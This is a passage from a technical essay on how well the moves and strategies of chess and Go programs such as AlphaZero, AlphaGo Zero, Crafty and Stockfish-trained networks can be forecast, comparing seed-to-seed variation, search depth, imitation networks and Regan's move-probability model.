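| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both pairings, the later version gained slightly more in the tactical openings. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that AlphaZero learned tactics earlier or faster, but note other explanations are possible.

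The evidence is weak even by that standard. If the games were independent, the 22-point difference in the first pairing would have a standard error of about 18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 29-point difference in the second would have a standard error of about 12 points, so chance is a less likely explanation, but games that start from the same ten positions aren't fully independent.

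Draws cause a bigger problem by hiding some of the improvement in positional openings. Quiet positions lead to more draws, which pull the expected score towards one half, so the later version's rating gain was smaller there. Measured by the share of decisive games it won, the later version had improved more in positional openings. It won 98% of these games in the first pairing and 91% in the second, compared with 95% and 81% from tactical openings. The difference in rating gain between the two kinds of opening was slightly larger in the second pairing than in the first, whereas one might expect it to shrink if tactics simply came first.

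Ratings can also be hard to extrapolate within a single training run. Each pairing in the table doubles the number of training steps. The first doubling added about 350 points and the second only about 140, so a straight line through the first would have overestimated the second by more than 200 points. The slowdown is not surprising, since individual Hex runs also levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also reduced the size of the parameter adjustments tenfold after 100,000 steps, in the middle of the second interval. The straight line would still have correctly predicted that the later version would be stronger, whereas extending the rising curve for 2.d4 would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

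### Corner sequences in Go

Go players study standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki, much as chess players study openings. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) recorded when AlphaGo Zero discovered such sequences during a three-day training run of 4.9 million self-play games. The program's rating rose smoothly throughout the run, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

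The program's favourite corner sequence changed several times while its rating climbed.

| Hours of training | Strength | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Concentrates on capturing stones, like a human beginner |
| 10 | | Most often plays a weak move in the corner |
| 19 | | Shows a basic understanding of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive |
| Within 24 | Overtakes a similar network trained on human games | |
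| 36 | Overtakes AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | |
| 47 | | Most often plays the 3-3 invasion in the corner |
| 70–72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 | Plays balanced games with several battles at once |

In the 3-3 invasion, a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner where the opponent already has a stone. DeepMind explains in notes on AlphaGo's innovations that the invasion secures the corner immediately. Professionals had long considered the textbook continuation unsuitable for the opening, because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which made the corner slightly less secure but gave away less influence.

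After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and its most common corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion. Silver and colleagues report that it later discovered a new variation and came to prefer it. Its repertoire evidently kept changing after it had become much stronger than any human player, though the switch isn't visible in its rating curve.

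AlphaGo Zero also learned some skills in an order that would surprise a human teacher. One example is the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A possible reason is that a ladder can take dozens of moves to resolve, so a search only a few moves deep doesn't show whether the stones will escape. The delay fits poorly with the idea that self-play programs learn tactics first, since the ladder is one of the most basic tactics in Go.

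The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a qualitatively different strategy. The corner variations it preferred by the end of training support this interpretation, because they were previously unknown. A forecaster could not have found them in a database of human games, and would have expected the older form of the invasion based on the checkpoint at 47 hours.

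## The same training repeated: which choices recur and which differ

AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences come from one three-day training run, so we can't tell from them whether a second run would have developed the same preferences. McGrath and colleagues provide a more direct test in chess, because they trained AlphaZero several times and changed only the random seed. The seed contains no information about chess, so if two of the finished programs play differently, nobody could have forecast the difference from the training method.

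### Four replies to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez starts with the moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. The table gives four networks' priors for Black's reply, each taken after a million training steps.

| Run | 3...Nf6 (the Berlin defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
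| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

A forecaster who had studied only run 1 would give run 2 a 5.5% probability of playing the Berlin defence. When run 2 plays it, the forecaster's log loss is −log₂ 0.055, or 4.2 bits, compared with 0.1 bits for someone who uses run 2's own prior. Assigning equal probability to Black's 30 legal moves would give a loss of 4.9 bits, so in this position knowing run 1's preferences is only slightly more useful than knowing the rules of chess.

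Run 3's prior would have predicted run 2's moves very well. If run 2 picks its moves at random according to its own prior, and the last column of the table counts as a single move, a forecaster using run 3's prior has an average log loss of 0.48 bits, compared with 0.47 using run 2's own prior and 4.1 using run 1's. Before run 2 finishes, though, the forecaster can't tell which of the earlier runs will predict it well.

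In all four runs, the two main replies together receive 93–95% of the probability, and 3...Bc5 receives about 1%. The networks are also similarly decisive, with entropies between 0.5 and 0.8 bits. From these runs, one could reasonably predict that a fifth network would strongly prefer one of the two main replies, but not which one.

In the table, about half of the uncertainty about the move comes from the seed. If a forecaster knows that one of these four networks will choose the move, but not which, the best forecast is the average of the four rows, and the uncertainty is 1.3 bits. Learning which network it is reduces this to 0.6 bits on average, which comes from the spread of probability within each prior.

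### How much four runs can show

Four runs show that both outcomes happen, but are too few to estimate precisely how often each occurs. Two of the four favoured the Berlin defence, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93% for the share of runs that favour it. Even if only one run in ten favoured it, four runs would still split evenly about 5% of the time.

Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take roughly 100 complete training runs. This is a practical reason strategy is harder to study than strength. A researcher can get a more precise rating by having the finished programs play more games, which takes little compute, but must train another program for each additional observation of the strategy that training produces.

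*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports that its network for ordinary chess also strongly preferred the Berlin defence. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this network may be one of the four rather than a fifth.

McGrath and colleagues didn't pick the Ruy Lopez at random. They chose it as an example of an opening where AlphaZero and human players can take different paths, so we can't tell from it how many other positions would divide the runs in the same way. They also charted the networks' preferences in other openings, including the French and Caro-Kann defences, but only for moves that at least one human player had made. If two runs had settled on different moves that no human had tried, the charts would not show it.

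The researchers find the split unsurprising because there is no major difference between the two replies in current chess theory. But people long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse for Black, and Kramnik recalls that chess engines in the 1990s put White about a pawn ahead in the endgame that often follows. He still relied on the defence in his 2000 world championship match against Kasparov, and it later became fashionable. A forecaster who had consulted human experts before that match would probably have expected a preference for 3...a6 in every run.

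Near-equality explains why different runs can choose different moves, but not why each run favours one so heavily. The search may explain this preference. When two moves have the same average value, the search formula divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to their priors. Training then pulls the priors towards those visit shares, so nothing corrects a lead that one move gained by accident. The network also gets more practice in the positions that follow its preferred move and may come to play them better, which would raise the move's score and increase its lead. Comparing how each network evaluates the two replies would help to test this explanation.

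### From the prior to the move

The table shows the networks' priors, whereas a program in a match searches before it moves. This difference only partly weakens the comparison, because training fits the priors to the results of 800-pass searches. A prior of 92.8% for the Berlin defence suggests that searches in self-play usually gave it most of their visits.

The search formula also allows an estimate of what it would take to overturn the preference. In run 2, 3...a6 needs a higher average value than 3...Nf6 to make up for its lower prior. With 800 passes divided equally between the two moves, and the constant of 1.5 from Braun's chess program, the difference in value would have to be

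$$1.5 \times (0.928 - 0.020) \times \frac{\sqrt{800}}{401} \approx 0.10$$

on the scale from −1 to 1, or about five percentage points of expected score. Two replies of nearly equal quality are unlikely to differ by that much, so a short search would normally keep the network's first choice.

With a million passes, the required difference falls to about 0.003, so a long search can choose a move on a tiny advantage. All four programs might then play the same move despite their different priors, if their networks all rated the same reply slightly higher. If the networks rated different replies higher, each program would probably keep its own preferred move. Giving each network progressively longer searches in the same position could test this.

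A single network can play differently from the same position. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, the program played 1,000 games against itself from each of several fixed openings, always choosing its best move, with no added noise. The results still varied because the search ran in parallel and its threads did not always finish in the same order. The seed therefore doesn't account for all the variation between games, though the variation from thread timing is probably small when one move is clearly better than the others.

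### How far ratings vary between runs

The contrast between strength and strategy would be clearest if the four programs were equally strong, but McGrath and colleagues don't give the programs' ratings. Equal strength is a plausible assumption, since the runs shared their settings and length, and a preference between two sound replies should barely affect a rating. Still, one program could be stronger or weaker than the others for reasons unrelated to the Ruy Lopez.

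The scaling studies give only indirect evidence. Neumann and Gros found that averaging over six seeds hardly changed their compute law, but their main text gives no figure for how far apart the six ratings were. They evidently considered the variation important, since they judged an earlier scaling study of Atari games hard to analyse partly because it had few data points, each from a single seed. Jones kept only the best rating at each level of compute, so his frontier in Hex does not show the spread between runs.

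The size of that spread determines how useful a rating forecast is to someone who can do only one run. In Connect Four, doubling the number of parameters adds about 106 points. If the ratings of runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 50 points, an agent with twice the parameters of another would be rated higher about 93% of the time. With a standard deviation of 100 points, it would be rated higher only 77% of the time. The straight lines would be the same in both cases if the researchers averaged enough runs.

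### What the runs had in common

The entropy of White's first move summarises many choices, so it is fairer to compare with a rating than a single reply is. It started at 4.32 bits in every run. After a million training steps, McGrath and colleagues found the following values in three of the runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of White's first move | 2.76 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.02 bits |
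| Effective number of moves | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Averaging the first two runs to forecast the third gives an error of 0.24 bits, while assuming no change from the start of training gives an error of 1.3 bits. By this measure, the breadth of AlphaZero's opening play is quite predictable. However, part of the agreement between runs comes from the settings rather than from chess, since every run had the same amount of noise in self-play.

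The two runs that the researchers probed for chess concepts, seed 1 and seed 3, also learned about material, threats and king safety in much the same way. If the seeds are numbered in the order of the table of replies, these two runs still settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

It makes sense that concepts recur more reliably than replies, because a network that misjudges the value of a rook will lose games until training corrects it, whereas a network that prefers 3...a6 to 3...Nf6 loses little or nothing. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because each probe score is an average across 30,000 positions. Two networks could have similar scores and still evaluate many individual positions differently.

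### Changing a rule instead of the seed

Slightly changing the rules of chess is another way to see which features of opening play persist. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, DeepMind researchers and Kramnik used the same settings to train AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each of which changed one main rule.

To measure the variety of openings, the researchers let a network's prior choose the moves for both sides for 20 plies, without search, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average negative log probability of these lines gives the entropy of the opening. They also measured how well one network predicts another's openings, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the extra log loss from predicting with the first network's probabilities instead of the second's own. The table gives the results in bits.

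| Rules | Entropy of the first 20 plies | Effective moves per ply | Surplus between this game and ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No castling | 39.9 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Pawns may always advance one or two squares ("Torpedo") | 40.2 | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 40.3 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 40.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary chess | 41.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
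| Stalemate counts as a win | 41.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 45.6 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Pawns may move backwards | 46.6 | 5.0 | 16.9 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 49.3 | 5.5 | 35.0 |
| Pawns may advance only one square | 56.2 | 7.0 | 29.3 |

The surplus is always measured by using a network trained on the game with more legal moves to predict play in the game with fewer. In the other direction it would be infinite, because the network would give some legal moves a probability of zero. The stalemate rule affects only the result of the game, not which moves are legal, so the surplus for that variant can be measured in both directions, and it is almost the same in each.

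A forecaster could not have predicted the variety of openings by counting legal moves. Banning castling slightly narrows the choice of openings, while banning the pawn's double step greatly widens it, even though both rules remove legal moves. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports that the game without the double step has fewer legal moves than any other variant but substantially more playable ones. This is probably because slower pawns create fewer immediate threats, which leaves both players free to develop their pieces in many different orders.

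The variety of openings can also stay nearly the same while the openings themselves change. Without castling, the entropy falls by only 1.3 bits over 20 plies, but predicting these openings with the network for ordinary chess would take 19 extra bits, or nearly one per ply. Similarly, all four networks had comparable entropy in the Ruy Lopez but placed most of their probability on different moves.

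The frequency of draws is only a rough guide to the variety of openings. In fast games, the no-castling and Torpedo variants both had fewer draws and less varied openings than ordinary chess. The variant that also lets pawns advance two squares from the third rank had fewer draws too, but more varied openings.

It is hard to say how much of each difference comes from the rules, because two runs of ordinary chess would also differ, and the researchers don't mention repeating the training of any variant with another seed. When the Ruy Lopez arises, using run 1's prior to forecast run 2 adds a surplus of 3.7 bits on Black's reply alone, which equals the entire surplus over 20 plies for the variant in which stalemate wins. The total effect of the seed would be smaller if the Ruy Lopez arose only occasionally, and larger if the runs also disagreed elsewhere. Training two networks on ordinary chess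 with different seeds and measuring the surplus between them would give a baseline.

The seed may affect one of the study's main explanations. In ordinary chess, the 20 plies after 1.e4 had an entropy of 34.2 bits, compared with 42.6 bits after 1.Nf3. Without castling, the figures were closer, at 39.6 and 41.0 bits. The researchers attribute much of the lower entropy after 1.e4 to the Berlin defence, in which White usually castles on the next move and the players then follow a long, well-known line towards equality. Banning castling removes that line. But runs 1 and 4 of the later study gave the Berlin defence less than 8%. If the researchers had trained a network like those, 1.e4 might have looked less restrictive in ordinary chess, and the effect of banning castling might have seemed smaller.

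The researchers also couldn't verify that the networks played all ten games equally well, because the variants had no established programs or experts to test them against. They assumed that small rule changes would leave the quality of play about the same. This is reasonable, but a weaker network may also spread its probability over more moves because it hasn't yet learned which ones are bad. Less complete learning could therefore explain some of the variety in the one-square game, though it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the game's entropy is so much higher than that of ordinary chess.

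## Forecasting a stronger program's moves from a weaker one

The four AlphaZero runs were probably about equally strong, so their different replies to the Ruy Lopez don't show how well a weaker player can forecast a stronger one. The argument about Deep Blue implies that a weaker forecaster must miss some moves, but not how many. Researchers have studied this by comparing one program's choices at different search depths, by training networks to imitate a stronger engine, and by building statistical models that turn an engine's evaluations into probabilities.

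### One program searching deeper

A traditional chess engine searches one ply ahead and picks a move, then starts again at two plies, and continues until its time runs out. The record of a 14-ply search therefore includes the moves the same program would have played with less time. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn used such records to count how often Hyatt's program Crafty changed its choice with each extra ply. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, on 343 positions from real games, and recomputed Crafty's results for the same positions.

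The table combines the counts from his *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* with his separate counts for middlegame positions and for the remaining positions, which are mostly endgames. Each figure is the share of positions in which the program chose a different move than it had when searching one ply less deeply.

| Depth in plies | DarkThought | Crafty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 31% |
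| 6 | 24% | 27% |
| 8 | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 24% | 17% |
| 12 | 15% | 17% |
| 14 | 14% | 15% |

At each ply from 11 to 14, both programs changed their choice of move in about 16% of positions. If the changes were independent, the 10-ply choice would stay the same through all four extra plies in about half of the positions. A 10-ply and a 14-ply search probably match more often than that, because programs sometimes return to an earlier choice. In about a quarter of the changes at these depths, the program went back to the move it had chosen two plies before. Heinz explains in *Experimental Results* that this typically happens when several good moves have nearly equal scores.

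About 40% of the changes introduced a move that the program had not preferred at any shallower depth. Heinz was astonished that such moves kept appearing at a similar rate however deep the search went. Even a forecaster allowed to name every move that the program preferred at any depth up to ten plies, about 2.5 moves per position, could therefore miss its choice at 14 plies. By Heinz's counts, the list would include that choice in at least 76% of positions for DarkThought and 73% for Crafty. A shallow search narrows some 30 legal moves to two or three, but may omit the deeper search's choice in up to about a quarter of positions.

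Heinz found no clear sign that changes of best move would become rarer beyond 14 plies. With 343 positions, a rate of 15% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so his sample was too small to show a gradual decline. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies and also searched 4,500 opening positions to 18. He found that the chance of a new best move falls exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game. Heinz's counts had suggested this difference between phases of the game. Between plies 11 and 14, the two programs together changed their best move 18% of the time in openings, 16% in middlegames and 14% later on.

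In Heinz's data, the combined rate fell from 26% at six plies to 15% at 14, losing about 7% of its value with each ply. If this exponential decline continued, the programs would still change their choice an average of about two more times per position as they searched indefinitely deeper. This is a rough extrapolation, and most of the changes would probably occur in a minority of unsettled positions.

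### What the extra depth is worth

The rating gain from searching longer also shrinks and is easier to forecast. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Laskos had the chess engine Houdini 3 play matches against itself, with one side examining twice as many positions per move as the other. The table shows four of his 13 matches.

| Positions examined per move | Longer search won | Drawn | Longer search lost | Rating gain |
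|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 16 million against 8 million | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 |

After 12 doublings, Laskos fitted the gain from the $n$th doubling with the formula

$$\frac{323}{0.0602\,n^{1.592} + 1}$$

The formula gives 71 points for the thirteenth doubling. He then ran the match, which took three days, and measured 68. The difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 12 points either way for 1,000 games. His extrapolation to unlimited search is much less certain. It put perfect play about 1,700 points above Houdini 3 at a standard tournament speed, but the estimate dropped by 60 points when he added one more match to the fit.

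The gain shrinks partly because of draws. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another discussion on the same forum, points out that gains per doubling fall much less if draws are left out. Laskos's results show this too. The longer search won 92% of the decisive games in the first match and 79% in the last, which convert to gains of 416 and 234 points. That is a much smaller proportional drop than the one from 303 to 68 with draws included.

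In a later test, *Doubling of time control*, fastgm had the engine Komodo 9.3 play 3,000 games against itself at each of eight doublings of thinking time. Each doubling let it search about two plies deeper. The first doubling added 144 points, or 73 per ply, and the last added 51, or 27 per ply. These plies aren't equivalent to Heinz's, because modern engines skip most branches of the tree and so reach a greater nominal depth.

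Neither Laskos nor fastgm recorded how often the longer search chose a different move. If the last doubling of Houdini's search changed one move in 20, running the shorter search would correctly predict the longer search's move 95% of the time. Over 1,000 games, the longer search won 194 more games than it lost. At 40 moves a game, it would have made 2,000 moves that differed from the shorter search's choice. If each extra win came from a single better move, about one in ten of those changed moves would account for all the extra wins.

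The forecaster would have no good way to pick out that tenth. In each of the 2,000 positions, the shorter search rated its chosen move highest. The forecaster might expect a change when two moves have close scores or the program's preferred move has changed recently, but only the deeper search can show whether the change wins a game. The rate of change also counts every change equally, so it can fall steadily while the few remaining changes include the ones that decide games.

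The opposite can also happen. A participant in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most* (2026) claims, without giving data, that top chess engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. Another participant suggests that gains shrink because an engine that has already searched for a long time has fewer opportunities to change its chosen move. That is plausible, but an engine close to perfect play could also keep switching between moves that all draw, without gaining any rating points.

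### Networks that imitate a stronger engine

A shallow search and a deep search share an evaluation function, so they might agree unusually often. But a network trained to imitate another program has to learn everything from examples. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's play a network could reproduce without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in each position. They then trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

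Monroe and colleagues later compared these three networks with their own. The table gives the original results and the results of two programs that search. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds the entire sequence of moves.

| Player | Searches ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
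| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 passes per move | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solves nearly as many puzzles as Stockfish, but its rating is 412 points lower, so it should score only about 9% in games between the two. It solves almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, which is rated 171 points higher. In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2,299.

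Ruoss and colleagues report the match rate with Stockfish's moves only for the small networks they used to compare training methods, so the effect of network size on that rate is unknown. These small networks had about 9 million parameters and learned from a million games. One kind predicted the value of each move, another predicted the value of each position, and a third predicted Stockfish's move directly. The last column gives each kind's rating relative to the third.

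| What the network learned to predict | Chose Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 |
| Stockfish's choice of move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |

The network trained to forecast Stockfish's moves was the worst at forecasting them. It had less to learn from, since each position supplied only one move instead of about 30 values. But when the researchers gave all three networks the same number of examples, it was still more than 250 rating points weaker than the other two. They suspect this is because the best move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives are.

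The match rate is also a weak indicator of strength here. Two networks that differed by about six percentage points in how often they chose Stockfish's move were 492 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score 94% against the weaker. The stronger network's extra matches must have included important moves, or its misses must have done less damage, or both.

### What the imitators miss

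Ruoss and colleagues asked chess masters to study the largest network's games. The masters attributed most of its losses against other programs to a single tactical oversight. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn on the edge of the board, and White trapped the bishop by advancing a pawn. Stockfish finds such replies by searching. The network relies only on its estimate, which can be accurate in most positions and badly wrong in a few.

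The masters also found that the network had its own style. It played aggressively and optimistically, often giving up material for long-term pressure or choosing moves that set the opponent difficult problems. Some of its sacrifices were sound, but Stockfish rated others poorly. In one game the network gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated its position as better, while Stockfish's evaluation favored the other side. On the next move, the network's evaluation switched to match Stockfish's. The network was trained only on Stockfish's evaluations, so its errors seem to have produced a style that Stockfish didn't have. Someone who studied the network to learn how Stockfish plays would have expected Stockfish to make more sacrifices than it does.

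Two of the network's other weaknesses came from the format of the data. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers also gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, however many moves it took. In completely won positions, the network therefore switched between different ways of winning, and sometimes drew or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The network's Lichess ratings therefore include some help from search, but only when the game was nearly over.

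The smallest network did much worse in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game. Its rating against programs was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. A forecaster trained on familiar positions may therefore fail when a stronger program leads the game into unfamiliar ones, where the program's moves would be most interesting to forecast.

### Turning evaluations into probabilities

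An engine can also help forecast the moves of weaker players. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who screens chess tournaments for cheating, built a model that predicts how often players of a given rating will choose each move. Unlike in the forecasts discussed so far, the engine is stronger than the players, so forecasting errors can't be due to its being too weak to understand the position.

In his blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), the engine first gives a value to every legal move. For each move $i$, the model takes the difference $\delta_i$ between that value and the value of the best move, and shrinks it when one side is far ahead. The probability of the move is then

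$$p_i = p_1^{\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the best move. If $\delta_i$ is zero, the exponent is 1 and the move is as likely as the best one. As $\delta_i$ grows, the exponent rises and the probability falls. The number $s$ measures sensitivity to small differences, and better players have lower values. A higher $c$, which measures consistency, makes large mistakes rarer. Regan chooses $s$ and $c$ so that two averages match the data: how often players choose the engine's first move, and how much value they lose per move.

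In a position from a 2014 German league game, for example, Black has just taken a pawn in the centre, and White can recapture with a pawn, a knight or a bishop. Stockfish 7 rates the pawn capture best, with the knight capture 0.42 pawns worse and the bishop capture 0.55 pawns worse. Scaling reduces these differences to 0.32 and 0.40, which the model converts to exponents of 3.56 and 4.15 for players rated around 2,050. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1 when $p_1$, the probability of the pawn capture, is 0.576. The knight capture therefore has a probability of $0.576^{3.56}$, or about 14%, and the bishop capture $0.576^{4.15}$, or about 10%. Moves that don't recapture make up the remaining 18% or so.

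| White's move | Original model | Extended model | Choices in 155 recorded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn recaptures | 57.6% | 79.5% | 97.4% |
| Knight recaptures | 14.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Bishop recaptures | 10.2% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Any other move | 18.2% | almost 0% | 0% |

The original model spreads its probabilities far too evenly across the moves in this position. Its average log loss over the 155 games is 0.85 bits, while the entropy of the players' choices is only 0.17 bits. The extended model accounts for how each move's value changed as the engine searched deeper, because a move that looks attractive at first may tempt weaker players. Its loss is lower, at 0.38 bits.

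Two moves later in the same game, Black has several reasonable choices. The database contains 911 games with this position. Black advanced the b-pawn one square in 683 of them, moved a rook to the d-file in 94 and advanced the a-pawn one square in 91. The entropy of these choices is about 1.3 bits. The extended model gives a probability of one in 100 million to both the rook move and a knight move that 12 players chose, including a former world championship candidate. Its log loss is 26.6 bits on each of those 106 games, which brings its average to about 4 bits. The original model spreads its probability more widely and averages roughly 2 bits.

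Yet the extended model had seemed much better. Regan fitted it to 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2,050, and it matched how often they chose the engine's first move, second move and so on five to ten times as closely as the original did. He compares it to a box of stopped watches. If runners in a large field are randomly given watches that stopped at different times, the readings can have the same distribution as the runners' real times, even though the watches timed nobody. Similarly, a model can give too much probability to one move and too little to another, and the errors will cancel out in the totals.

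Both positions come from well-known openings, so players may have been repeating moves they had studied instead of working them out during the game. Regan leaves such positions out of his cheating tests for this reason. Even so, assigning a probability of one in 100 million to a move that a tenth of players choose is a serious error, however accurate the forecasts are on average.

In his course notes *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), Regan describes a later version that limits the influence of shallower searches to keep the model stable. It ranks an inferior move as most likely in 10–20% of positions, and its predictions are two to three percentage points better overall. The improvement is modest given the engine's knowledge of the game. In the games Regan used in 2017, players chose the engine's first move only 47% of the time.

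### One good move or several

Averages such as 47% or 63% combine very different kinds of positions. The small network that chose Stockfish's move in 63% of ordinary positions solved 83% of puzzles, which nearly always have one correct move at each step. Solving a puzzle can take several correct moves, so the network's accuracy per move was at least 20 points higher in puzzles, and it would be about 91% if every solution took two moves. The gap probably arises because ordinary positions often have several moves of similar value, and choosing a different one from Stockfish's counts as a miss. Puzzles are hard for people, so the network's higher accuracy on them can't be due to their being simple.

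This supports the idea that near-ties cause many forecasting errors, although some errors also come from how the researchers built the data. When Stockfish gave several moves exactly the same value, they arbitrarily picked one as the correct answer, so even a perfect copy of Stockfish's evaluations would have scored below 100%. A fairer test would report the match rate separately for positions with one, two, and three or more good moves, along with how much value the network lost when it missed.

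Regan showed a similar difference with human players. Judging by the quality of their moves, a group of amateurs played at a level of about 1,725 overall, but only about 1,500 in positions with at least five moves within 0.2 pawns of the best. In these positions, a form of entropy that he used to measure how widely the engine's evaluations spread the choice across moves rose from 2.49 to 2.94. The amateurs' level varied far more with the time they took, from above 2,800 for moves made within eight seconds to below 1,100 for moves that took five minutes or longer.

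The quick moves probably included many forced recaptures and other obvious replies, which a beginner and a grandmaster would both play. Predicting these correctly reveals almost nothing about the player. Adding more of them to a test raises every forecaster's match rate and makes weak and strong forecasters harder to tell apart.

Regan's model can also be used to estimate how entropy should change with rating. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and a position has two reasonable moves, the second worse by 0.2 on the model's scale. A player with an $s$ of 0.135, typical of a rating around 2,050, plays the better move 70% of the time. A player with an $s$ of 0.065, close to that of the best players, plays it 77% of the time. The entropy falls from 0.88 bits to 0.77, so the stronger player is slightly easier to forecast for someone who knows the values of the moves.

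If the two moves have the same value, however, $\delta$ is zero and $s$ makes no difference, so the basic formula gives each move 50% at every rating. Regan found that real players choose the tied move that the engine lists second only about 0.62 times as often as the one it lists first, with some variation by rating, apparently because the first move tends to look better early in the search. This bias barely helps prediction, since a choice of 62% to 38% still has an entropy of 0.96 bits. On this model, players become more predictable as they improve only where some moves are clearly better than others.

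### Comparing engines with one another

Programmers have a simpler test for how similarly two engines play. They give both engines the same few thousand positions, allow them almost no search, and count how often the two choose the same move. Programmers mainly use the test to detect engines that copy another's evaluation function, but it also measures how well one version of a program predicts the next version's moves.

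One such comparison used 8,238 positions and included five versions of Crafty, the program in Hyatt and Newborn's experiment, along with an unrelated engine called Fruit.

| Engines compared | Same move |
|---|---|
| Crafty 23.3 and Crafty 23.4 | 98.6% |
| Crafty 23.4 and Crafty 24.1 | 85.7% |
| Crafty 24.1 and Crafty 25.1 | 77.0% |
| Crafty 23.3 and Crafty 25.1 | 77.5% |
| Crafty 20.13 and Crafty 25.1 | 48.3% |
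| Fruit 2.1 and Crafty 25.1 | 57.1% |

Fruit would have predicted Crafty 25.1's moves better than Crafty 20.13 would have. Fruit and Crafty may have come to agree because both improved, or because their programmers adopted the same published ideas. Agreement between Crafty versions also doesn't fall steadily as the versions get further apart. Version 23.3 matched version 25.1 slightly more often than the more recent version 24.1 did.

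The test almost eliminates search, which provides most of an engine's strength. Two engines with different evaluations might agree more often in real games, where both can calculate that a move wins a piece. The comparison also omits the engines' ratings, so it can't show how fast agreement falls as the gap in strength widens.

The same method could test forecasts of opening choices, which none of these experiments attempted. The three networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained would suit this test well, because they learned from the same games and the researchers have released them. A forecaster could record how the networks with 9 million and 136 million parameters play in several hundred opening positions, and use their choices to predict those of the network with 270 million. For comparison, the test would also need a second network of the largest size, trained with a different seed.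 If the smaller networks predicted the largest one's choices about as well as this second network did, the difference in strength would explain little of the remaining error.

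## Tournaments among many programs: what a single rating leaves out

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had a much higher rating against people than against other programs. Part of the difference may arise because ratings from separate groups of opponents need not share a zero point. But programs probably also exploit the network's tactical oversights more often than people do. A single rating can't capture this, because using one assumes that a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A tournament in which every program plays every other can test that assumption.

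### Splitting a table of results

Let $P_{ij}$ be player $i$'s expected score against player $j$. Running the Elo formula backwards turns each score into a gap in rating points:

$$d_{ij} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}}$$

The average of player $i$'s gaps against everyone in the table, counting zero for itself, is a measure of its strength, $r_i$. Each gap then has two parts:

$$d_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

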